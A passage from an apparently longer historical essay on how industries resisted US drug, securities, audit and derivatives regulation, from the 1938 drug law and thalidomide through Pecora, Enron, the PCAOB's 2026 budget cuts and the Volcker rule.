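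Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938, a company with a new drug had to submit its safety tests, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, but the company did not have to show that the drug worked. If officials did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, though officials could extend this period to 180 days. The Act also required adequate directions and warnings on drugs, and removed the need to prove fraud when a label made a false claim.

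### Kefauver's bill and thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought prices were too high. Upjohn, for example, charged 14 cents for a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to make, and its president testified that the company had based the price on competing treatments such as insulin. The hearings changed direction when a former drug executive, discussing misleading advertisements, added that some of the products did not work. FDA historian John Swann describes the hearings in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

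Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made companies license their drugs to competitors after three years, for a fee of 8 per cent. It would also have allowed patents on modified versions of old drugs only if they were better than the originals, and required proof that every new drug worked.

In *The price of pills*, Wilkening (2019) describes the campaign against the bill. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association said that the bill threatened the industry's existence "in its present form". Companies presented it as an attack on free enterprise and ran magazine advertisements contrasting American medicines with Soviet ones. Parke-Davis used its internal magazine to ask employees and shareholders to write to Congress, and a Michigan senator received many nearly identical letters. The American Medical Association (AMA), which got much of its income from drug advertising in its journal, argued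 that only doctors using a drug in practice could tell whether it worked.

Some supporters of reform also criticized the bill. The New England Journal of Medicine backed most of it but asked why drug makers should follow different patent rules from everyone else. Kefauver lost the Kennedy administration's support because he refused to drop any provision. Officials, several senators and industry representatives then met without his knowledge and produced a substitute. According to Xconomy's *The Enduring Success of a Healthcare Radical*, the substitute left out the patent provisions and severely weakened the ones on safety and efficacy.

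Meanwhile an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, was holding up an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in more than 40 countries. The William S. Merrell Company had applied in September 1960, and Kelsey thought its evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. The company could start selling the drug if she did not act within 60 days, so she returned the application as incomplete. Merrell complained to her superiors, who supported her. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to babies born with missing or stunted limbs. Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

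American newspapers took little notice until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post. It then emerged that Merrell had supplied the unapproved drug as an "investigation" to more than 1,000 doctors, who had given it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients. Kennedy signed a strengthened bill in October.

The new law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that a drug worked. Companies had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could start selling if an official missed a deadline. Patients in trials had to give informed consent. Congress also moved the advertising of prescription drugs from the FTC to the FDA, partly reversing the industry's victory of 1938, but it did not restore Kefauver's patent provisions.

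Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market, so the scandal was a poor argument for requiring proof of efficacy. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic", and adds that tests on pregnant rats and mice would not have revealed the birth defects. Panic may explain why Congress voted when it did, but it does not explain the efficacy rule, which Kefauver had put in his bill a year before the scandal, after 17 months of hearings.

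### Testing the drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also covered drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and panels of specialists assessed several thousand products. When the agency began to remove the ones that failed, the manufacturers sued.

Upjohn argued that the wide use of Panalba, a pill that combined two antibiotics, showed that it worked, because doctors would not keep prescribing a drug that failed. The AMA had made a similar argument against Kefauver. A federal appeals court held in *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970) that commercial success was not substantial evidence of effectiveness. The manufacturers' association challenged the FDA's definition of a well-controlled study and at first won, because the agency had skipped public comment. The FDA then took comments and reissued the rule,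 which a court in Delaware upheld in *PMA v. Richardson* (1970).

The companies could still have slowed the review by demanding a full hearing on every product. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to a company with no well-controlled studies to present. Hynson itself won a hearing because the Court thought the company's evidence might qualify.

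By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. "Ineffective" meant that nobody had produced good evidence that the drug worked, not that it had been proven useless. Still, doctors had been prescribing many of these products for decades, so the result counts heavily against the AMA's claim that practice alone would sort good drugs from bad.

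### The cost of delay

The industry's strongest objection was that slow approval also kills people. Patients injured by a bad drug can complain, but those who die because a good one has not been approved seldom know that it exists. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law in a 1973 article. Companies had introduced about 40 new compounds a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated how many they would have introduced without the law and attributed the shortfall to it. He then weighed the lost benefits against the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, and concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that many drugs reached patients years earlier in Britain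 than in the United States, a gap that became known as the "drug lag".

Critics replied that introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. The FDA argued that the missing drugs were mostly minor variations and that important ones were arriving about as often as before. Introductions also fell in Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy by law until the 1970s. But the economist Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had fallen more in the United States than in Britain. The law probably caused only part of the decline, whereas Peltzman assumed it caused all of it.

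Wardell's best-known example was practolol, a British heart drug of the type called beta-blockers, which he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then found that it damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But other beta-blockers turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks, and Americans had waited longer for those too.

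Congress responded to these complaints in ways that suited the companies. In 1984 it extended drug patents to make up for time spent on approval. Wilkening notes that this was the opposite of what Kefauver had wanted. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying the FDA a fee for each application, and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. Drug makers accepted the fees once the money was tied to faster reviews, whereas the meatpackers had refused to pay for their inspectors.

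Reviews became much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems, although the FDA disputed some of the data. If both findings are right, faster review did more good than harm on average, but the deadlines sometimes led to hurried decisions. The fees also left the FDA dependent on the industry for much of its drug-review budget.

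### Unreported trials

Drug companies run most of the trials on which approval depends, and for decades they could keep unfavourable ones out of the journals. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only about half of all the trials to be so.

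In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results. A 2007 federal law required companies and universities to report the results of most drug trials on a public website, usually within a year of completion, and allowed fines of $10,000 a day.

In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that of 4,209 trials due to report under this law, 41 per cent had met the deadline and 64 per cent had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, so industry resistance cannot be the main explanation. A more likely explanation is that nobody had paid a fine. The FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

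### Opioids

The FDA approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release opioid, in 1995. Its label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce" the risk of abuse, and Purdue's sales staff told doctors that it was less addictive than other opioids. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding, the offence for which the FDA had seized Elixir Sulfanilamide 70 years earlier. The penalties came to about $600 million, but Purdue kept selling the drug and pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020.

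Efficacy trials lasting a few weeks could not show how many people would become addicted over several years, or where the pills would end up. A different agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration, supervised the wholesalers who shipped them. It could suspend a wholesaler at once if it found an "imminent danger" to the public. In 2016, with the wholesalers' support and no recorded opposition, Congress passed a law that defined such a danger as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat. Supporters said that the old standard was vague and that suspensions could cut off patients in pain. The agency's chief administrative law judge wrote that the new standard was almost impossible to meet. But suspensions had already dropped steeply before 2016, so the law cannot account for most of the decline.

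Thousands of lawsuits by states, cities and individuals drove Purdue into bankruptcy in 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded the company's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new settlement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it due from the Sacklers over 15 years. Claimants who reject this one can still sue the family. The plan provides for a new company, Knoa Pharma, to take over Purdue's business in 2026 under a duty to serve the public, and for the release of millions of Purdue's internal documents.

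## Securities: company disclosure and independent auditors

The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 let a company sell shares in a hopeless business as long as it told buyers the truth and had an outside accountant check its figures. Officials could not block a bad investment the way the drug laws let them keep a product off the market. The company paid the accountant, and some proposals for auditing AI companies would copy this arrangement.

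### What investors could not see

Before 1933, state laws and stock exchange rules governed what companies had to tell buyers of their securities (shares, bonds and similar investments). The New York Stock Exchange had gradually begun to insist on quarterly earnings reports, but many older companies had signed agreements that required figures only once or twice a year. *The work of the Stock Exchange* lists the reasons companies gave for not reporting more often. Companies said that a special sale could distort a shop's quarterly earnings, and that competitors outside the exchange published few figures or none. Even annual reports could omit basic facts. According to Time, the New York Sun complained that General Foods and National Dairy Products had left sales out of their reports for 1931.

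Scholars disagree about how much the new laws added. An FTC study found it difficult to identify any information that the early federal rules required and earlier rules did not. *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System* argues the opposite after examining 25 prospectuses, the documents that describe a new security to buyers. The FTC study also noted that most complaints before 1933 were about how hard it was to catch violators. A national regulator could help with that even if it required no new information.

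### The Pecora hearings

The Senate Banking Committee began investigating Wall Street in March 1932 and learned little for eleven months because bankers refused to hand over records and evaded questions. In January 1933 it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor. He subpoenaed the banks' files, and he and his staff read thousands of documents before the witnesses testified.

The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)* reports that Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, admitted earning more than $1.2 million in 1929 and selling bank shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. His bank had lent money to Cuban sugar companies that could not repay it. The bank then issued $50 million of new stock and, without telling investors, passed the money to an affiliate that bought into the Cuban sugar industry.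 Edgar Brown, a customer, testified that the bank's brokers had persuaded him to exchange $225,000 of government bonds for shares, then shamed him out of selling as prices fell.

*FDIC Created* recounts that an executive of Chase National Bank profited during the crash by betting against his own company's shares. J. P. Morgan Jr. paid no personal income tax for three years, according to ThinkAdvisor (2007), and his firm kept a "preferred list" of people who could buy shares at a discount. Time's *Wealth on Trial* reported that the list included officials of both political parties.

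The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* says Pecora set out to discredit Wall Street to make fundamental reform possible. He therefore chose his witnesses selectively, but much of his evidence came from the banks' own files. Much of the conduct he exposed was legal, so prosecuting a few bankers would not have stopped it.

In May 1933 Congress passed the Securities Act, which required companies offering new securities to the public to register them with the FTC and publish a prospectus with accounts certified by an independent accountant. Directors could be liable for false statements. Sanders quotes the law's stated aim of "full and fair disclosure" in *Accounting Aspects of the Securities Act*. The law largely left trading in existing shares to the exchanges.

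### Richard Whitney and the 1934 Act

A bill introduced in February 1934 gave the FTC power over the exchanges and over every company listed on them. Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, had told Pecora's staff that the exchange was "a perfect institution". The exchange had earlier refused President Hoover's request to ban pools, in which traders acted together to push a share's price up or down.

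Whitney tried to recruit the rest of American business against the bill. Time's *Read the Bill!* reported that brokerage firms sent warnings to 1,200 branch offices at his prompting, and that he wrote to the heads of 800 listed companies. In the letter, the New York Stock Exchange (1934) explained the clauses that affected their companies. Companies would have to file monthly sales figures, and everything they filed would be public. The FTC could prescribe how they valued their assets, and violations could bring ten years in prison. The letter spent one sentence on the rules on trading, the bill's main subject, saying they would destroy the market for the companies' shares.

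Some of these objections were reasonable. Publishing monthly figures could help unlisted competitors, and investors could sue over a false statement they had never read. Whitney also offered an alternative. In a letter to President Roosevelt that April, he wrote that the exchanges earnestly wanted "a sound regulatory statute" (Whitney, 1934).

Accounts differ on the strength of the campaign against the bill. The U.S. Senate Historical Office calls the opposition weak. The SEC Historical Society describes a massive letter-writing campaign and quotes the bill's House sponsor, Sam Rayburn, calling the opposition the "richest and most ruthless lobby" Congress had known. But HistoryNet reports that Rayburn used those words about electric utilities a year later.

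The U.S. Congress' *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (1934) dropped the bill's requirement for monthly reports and cut the maximum prison term from ten years to two. The bill would have made all hearings public, whereas under the Act they "may be public". The Act also let companies withhold trade secrets and object to the publication of what they filed. The bill would have stopped exchange members from trading for customers and for themselves at the same time, but the Act only ordered a study of the idea.

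Congress also moved enforcement from the FTC to a new body, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Senator Carter Glass thought the FTC had been too harsh, and businesses supported the change because they hoped for more influence over the new commission. James Landis, one of the bill's drafters, opposed the change because businesses might gain that influence.

Most importantly for Whitney's members, the exchange remained their first regulator. It had to register with the SEC, enforce the law on its own members and be able to expel them. The SEC could change an exchange's rules on certain subjects, but only after asking the exchange to change them and offering it a hearing. This arrangement was partly a concession and partly a practical choice. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, who argued that direct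 government control on a wide scale would be ineffective even if exchanges were less diligent than officials wished.

Whitney's own case tested this arrangement. Traflet's *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* recounts that he had for years illegally pledged customers' securities as collateral for loans and taken money from an exchange benefit fund. He sat on the committee that policed members' conduct, which helped him escape detection for eight years, until a clerk reported the missing money. An SEC (1938) paper on the case criticised "the absence of any real financial supervision" of brokers.

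The exchange had approved a reorganisation a few weeks earlier, after the SEC's chairman, William Douglas, threatened to take it over. Whitney's faction expected to delay the changes, but his disgrace in March 1938 ended its resistance. The exchange appointed a paid president and put three representatives of the public on its board. It kept its role as first regulator, and for almost four decades the SEC usually let the exchanges take the lead.

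### The telegrams from Warren, Pennsylvania

In 1935 Congress considered a bill against utility holding companies, which owned shares in electric companies and often in other holding companies. A few owners could control dozens of local utilities with little money of their own by controlling the holding company at the top. A provision that opponents called the "death sentence" would have let the SEC abolish any holding company that controlled more than one connected regional system after 1 January 1938.

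*New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018) reports that more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill reached Congress by the end of June. The Senate kept the bill's "death sentence" provision by one vote. On 1 July the House rejected it, with only 146 members in favour.

Representative Denis Driscoll had meanwhile received more than 800 telegrams from Warren, a small town in his Pennsylvania district. Nearly three-quarters carried names from the early part of the alphabet, suggesting that someone had taken them in order from a directory. Many of the people named said they had not sent a telegram.

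A Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama called the manager of the town's telegraph office. According to the United Press Association's *Utility Companies*, he testified that a utility's representative had written the messages, signed 1,300 of them with names from the city directory and paid for them. The utility, Associated Gas & Electric, had also paid messengers three cents for each signature they collected. One messenger, aged 19, drew laughter at the hearing when he said he had explained the bill to the people who signed. Time reported testimony about some 2,000 more telegrams from the city of York. The company had destroyed records, but telegraph offices kept copies of messages and knew who had paid.

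The U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation* says private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams. Some of the other senders may still have been real, since a shareholder could agree to a message that the company paid for. Wendell Willkie, who ran another holding company, said the fakes were a tiny share of the protests. Even if all 15,000 were fake, they would be under 2 per cent of the 800,000 protests, though nobody checked most of the rest. Many shareholders had good reason to fear for their savings, so the fraud did not show that the whole opposition was invented.

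The committee's methods became a scandal. Black obtained tax returns of the bill's opponents, including Representative James Wadsworth Jr., whose father had weakened the meat inspection bill in 1906. His staff then searched about five million private telegrams with help from the Federal Communications Commission, most of them unrelated to Warren. Time's *Black Booty* describes a suit by a Chicago law firm whose messages Black had demanded. Court rulings in 1936 limited the committee's powers.

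The House accepted a revised bill in August by 219 votes to 142. The exposure of the telegrams had embarrassed the utilities, but Roosevelt had also compromised. The revised bill let a holding company keep additional systems if they could not survive alone, with at most two layers of ownership above each utility. Willkie's company and others refused to register and went to court. The Supreme Court upheld registration in 1938 and the Act's constitutionality in 1946. By 1958 only 18 registered interstate holding companies remained.

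### Auditors who depend on their clients

When senators considered using government auditors in 1933, Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued for private firms. Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

Audits are meant to protect investors, but for most of the century a company's managers in practice chose its auditor. An auditor who refused to approve the accounts could lose years of fees. Accountants answered that no single client was worth a ruined reputation. That was a good argument about a whole firm, but a weaker one about a partner whose career depended on one large client. Consulting increased the conflict of interest, because a company could punish a strict auditor by cancelling its consulting work, without the publicity of dismissing the auditor. By the SEC's figures, consulting and similar services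 grew from 13 per cent of the largest accounting firms' revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999.

The firms and their clients also fought over accounting rules. A company that paid an engineer $100,000 in cash recorded that amount as an expense, but if it gave the engineer stock options (rights to buy its shares later at a fixed price) worth the same amount, it usually recorded no expense. In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, proposed counting options as an expense.

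Technology companies and the large audit firms objected that nobody could value employee options reliably, and that the expense would wipe out young companies' reported profits and make it hard for them to raise money. The valuation problem was real, because the standard formulas were designed for options that people could trade. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal, and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have made the board's rules subject to SEC approval. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, advised the board to back down, which he later called his biggest mistake in the job. The board settled for disclosure in the notes to the accounts.

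The board finally required companies to report stock options as an expense in 2004, although the House had voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have blocked most of the requirement. Many companies then granted fewer options, but technology companies continued to raise capital.

In June 2000, Levitt proposed to address the consulting conflict by banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audited. Arthur Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG opposed the ban. Ernst & Young, which had just sold its consulting business, and PricewaterhouseCoopers, which planned to, were willing to accept limits. Dozens of members of Congress wrote to the SEC, and some threatened its funding. Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron, wrote to defend his company's arrangements with Andersen. In November the SEC adopted a compromise that allowed much of the consulting to continue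 but required companies to disclose what they paid for it.

The firms' best argument was that nobody had shown that consulting corrupted audits. A panel set up at the SEC's request had found no case of harm, and thought the consulting had improved about a quarter of the audits it examined. But in 2002 the accounting researchers Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found a much weaker link. The conflict of interest is obvious, but its average effect on audits is still uncertain.

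### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Enron had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that it treated as independent. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. In November Enron announced that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

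Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Reform seemed to be losing momentum by the spring of 2002. The House had passed a mild bill by Michael Oxley of Ohio, who had criticized Levitt in 2000. Accountants were lobbying heavily against a stronger Senate bill by Paul Sarbanes of Maryland. Then, on 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which spread the expense over many years and turned losses into profits. Its internal auditors had found the fraud, and Andersen, its outside auditor, had missed it. Three weeks later, the Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0, and President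 George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

The Act banned most of the services Levitt had tried to restrict, but auditors could still sell tax advice. It also required chief executives to certify the accounts personally and a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, though the company still paid the auditor's fees.

### Inspecting the auditors

The Act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises. The PCAOB sets auditing standards and can fine or bar audit firms. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. Most of its money comes from a fee on public companies.

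Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, usually concentrating on the riskier ones, and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 they found too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. In 2024 the figure was 39 per cent overall and 20 per cent for the four largest firms. The sample is not random, so these rates do not apply to audits in general. They also do not mean that the accounts were wrong, since an auditor can approve correct figures without checking them properly.

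The PCAOB's published inspection reports describe faulty audits without naming the companies audited. The board must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, some of them through a former PCAOB employee it had hired. It reviewed those audits again before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

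### What section 404 cost

Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as rules on who may approve a payment. The auditor must then give its own opinion of those controls. In 2003 the SEC estimated that the managers' part would cost the average company about $91,000 a year.

In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The SEC's estimate had left out auditors' fees, but even without them the companies spent about $3 million each, more than thirty times the estimate. They were much larger than average, with revenues of around $5 billion, and their managers had an interest in reporting high costs, but the SEC's estimate was still far too low.

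One reason was the PCAOB's first standard for this work, which led auditors to test even minor controls in detail. The board replaced it in 2007. In an SEC survey published in 2009, the average annual cost for companies subject to the full requirement had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Compliance cost small companies more relative to their size, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands from the auditor's opinion.

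That threshold also let researchers measure the effects. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below it, and found that those required to comply reported their earnings more cautiously. But they also paid much higher audit fees and lost market value, so for small companies the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay later estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They attributed larger losses to the exemption, including $719 million in lower earnings at companies that failed to find and fix weak controls. Their study included costs that appear only over several years, but they had to estimate which exempt companies had undisclosed problems. Neither study supports applying the full requirement to every company or provides much evidence about the largest ones.

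### Attempts to abolish or shrink the PCAOB

Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised, joined a free-market group in suing to have the board declared unconstitutional. The SEC could remove board members only for serious misconduct, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. It struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the law in place.

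The board survived, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will. The SEC removed the chairman in 2021, under a Democratic administration, and the next chair resigned at the SEC's request in July 2025, under a Republican one.

In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the SEC, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and senators dropped it.

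The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the fee that funds the board "functions as a tax" on companies. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). His career there gives him expert knowledge of auditing and a long association with a firm the board inspects.

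The SEC is also hiring its own group to investigate auditors, which may take over much of the PCAOB's enforcement. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, argues for the change on the grounds that the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, so firms drag them out to delay bad publicity. The SEC does not have to keep its cases secret, so the transfer could strengthen enforcement if the new group has enough staff.

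The PCAOB's own proposals look more like a retreat. In June 2026 it proposed rescinding some quality-control rules adopted in 2024, including one that required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It also asked for public comment on its agenda for the first time. On 1 October, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reported that the board had revised its plans.

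## Banks and derivatives: resistance before and after the 2008 crisis

In 1998 the head of a small federal agency asked whether it should do more to oversee derivatives traded outside exchanges. Two years later, Congress barred the agency from overseeing most of them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress reversed itself with the Dodd-Frank Act. Banks and business groups then fought the new law in rulemaking, in court and in Congress, as companies had fought Sarbanes-Oxley.

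### Brooksley Born's request for comment

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or an interest rate. Two parties make an over-the-counter derivative privately rather than on an exchange. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of mortgage bonds and pays a dealer $50,000 a year to cover its losses if the borrowers default. If the bonds fall to $4 million after a default, the dealer owes the fund $6 million. A dealer that has sold the same protection to 100 funds collects $5 million a year and could owe $600 million. No exchange makes the dealer set money aside, and each fund knows only about its own contract.

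Contracts like this one, called credit default swaps, were new in 1998. Most of the market then consisted of interest-rate swaps, in which one party typically pays a fixed rate and receives a variable one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, had exempted most swaps from its rules in 1993. On 7 May 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, asked for public comment on whether to change this approach. In a press release, the CFTC (1998) quoted her as saying that "substantial changes" in the market required a review. The full request, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, covered clearing, capital, record-keeping and sales practices, among other subjects, but proposed no rules.

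The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and the SEC's Arthur Levitt objected, expressing "grave concerns" in a statement from the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998). They doubted that the CFTC had authority over much of this market and said they were prepared to ask Congress for a law to settle the question.

They worried mainly that the request would make existing contracts legally uncertain. The law generally prohibited futures contracts outside an exchange. If swaps counted as futures, a company that had lost money on one might argue in court that the contract was void. Born answered part of this objection by promising that any new rules would apply only to new contracts.

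Securities dealers also disputed the CFTC's authority. Their trade association's letter, *SIA Submits Comments to the CFTC on the CFTC's Concept Release* (SIFMA, 1998), argued that a swap did not fall under futures law just because it had similar economic effects, and that Congress had reserved that decision for itself. James Leach, the chairman of the House Banking Committee, objected to the inquiry itself. InvestmentNews reported that he warned against upsetting markets "in the guise of formal inquiries" and said the CFTC had less expertise in finance than the agencies that opposed it.

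That July, Congress considered bills to stop the CFTC from acting. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born warned a House committee that one bill would keep the agency from intervening in market emergencies. Six days later, she urged senators to be wary of a similar Treasury draft.

In September a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to rescue it. The crisis might have drawn the attention to derivatives that Born needed, but in October Congress barred the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps until the following spring. Born left the agency in 1999.

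### The law of 2000 and the crisis of 2008

In November 1999 the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, now under Born's successor, jointly recommended excluding most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the law on futures. Congress excluded them in December 2000 through the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it attached to a long spending bill. The Act also limited the SEC mostly to pursuing fraud involving swaps, and it preempted state gambling laws that might have voided some of the contracts.

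Supporters argued that sophisticated parties could look after themselves, but a large dealer's failure can harm people who never signed a contract with it. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives grew from about $95 trillion in 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value overstates the money at risk because it is only the amount used to calculate payments. The contracts' market value in 2008 was about $20 trillion.

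American International Group (AIG), an insurance company, had sold credit default swaps on tens of billions of dollars of bonds tied to risky mortgages. It had not set aside the money a clearing house would have required. When the bonds lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its customers demanded collateral that it did not have. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government later committed up to $182 billion.

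The official commission on the crisis divided 6–4 in 2011. The majority called the 2000 law "a key turning point" toward the crisis. Peter Wallison, one of the four dissenters, blamed government housing policy and noted that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps. The aftermath of the investment bank Lehman Brothers' failure is also evidence for Wallison's side, since sellers of swaps on its debt had to pay a net total of only about $5 billion and did so without further failures.

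The bad mortgages would have caused heavy losses under any derivatives law, although swaps let investors bet on the same mortgages many times over. The gap in oversight explains more of AIG's collapse, but not all of it. AIG also lost billions on a separate securities-lending business, and another federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had the power to examine the company but missed the danger. The CFTC might have missed it too. A rule requiring sellers of swaps to set money aside would have helped even if no official had understood AIG's business, but no one knows whether Born's inquiry would have led to such a rule.

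### Writing the Volcker rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required dealers to report their swaps to databases and send most standard ones through clearing houses. These changes largely took effect, and clearing houses now handle most interest-rate swaps.

The Volcker rule, another part of the Act, left more for regulators to decide. It bars banks from trading for their own profit but lets them buy and sell to serve customers. A bank that buys $50 million of bonds on Monday and sells them at a profit on Friday might be doing either, and five agencies had to agree on how to tell the difference.

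In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), Kimberly Krawiec, then a law professor at Duke University, studied who tried to influence the regulators writing the Volcker Rule. She analysed about 8,000 letters sent to a council of regulators before its study of the rule. She also examined the meeting logs of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the CFTC, the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) from before they proposed the rule in October 2011. American law does not usually require agencies to disclose such meetings, but these agencies had chosen to publish theirs.

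Most of the letters supported a strong rule. Krawiec counted 7,316 copies of a single form letter and 515 other letters from private individuals (*The Sausage Making of Financial Reform, II*, The Faculty Lounge, 2011). CLMR's *Gaming the System* gives a lower figure of about 6,550 identical letters. The individuals' own letters averaged 86 words (Krawiec, *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers*, The Faculty Lounge, 2011). One writer asked, "just how stupid do you think the working class is?" Banks and trade groups often sent legal arguments and detailed data, and they took part in the great majority of the meetings.

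An official who has to define "trading for customers" can get much more help from a letter that proposes a definition and backs it with trading records than from thousands of letters asking for a strong rule. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, places Krawiec's article among studies finding that rulemaking is "systemically biased in favor of regulated firms". But Krawiec's counts measure access, which does not prove that officials did what the banks asked.

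Banks also recruited their clients as allies. Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform* cites a Bloomberg report that some banks recommended consultants and law firms to help clients write letters against the proposal. These clients were real, unlike many of the names on the utilities' telegrams of 1935, and some had reason to worry that banks would trade less and make it more expensive to sell bonds.

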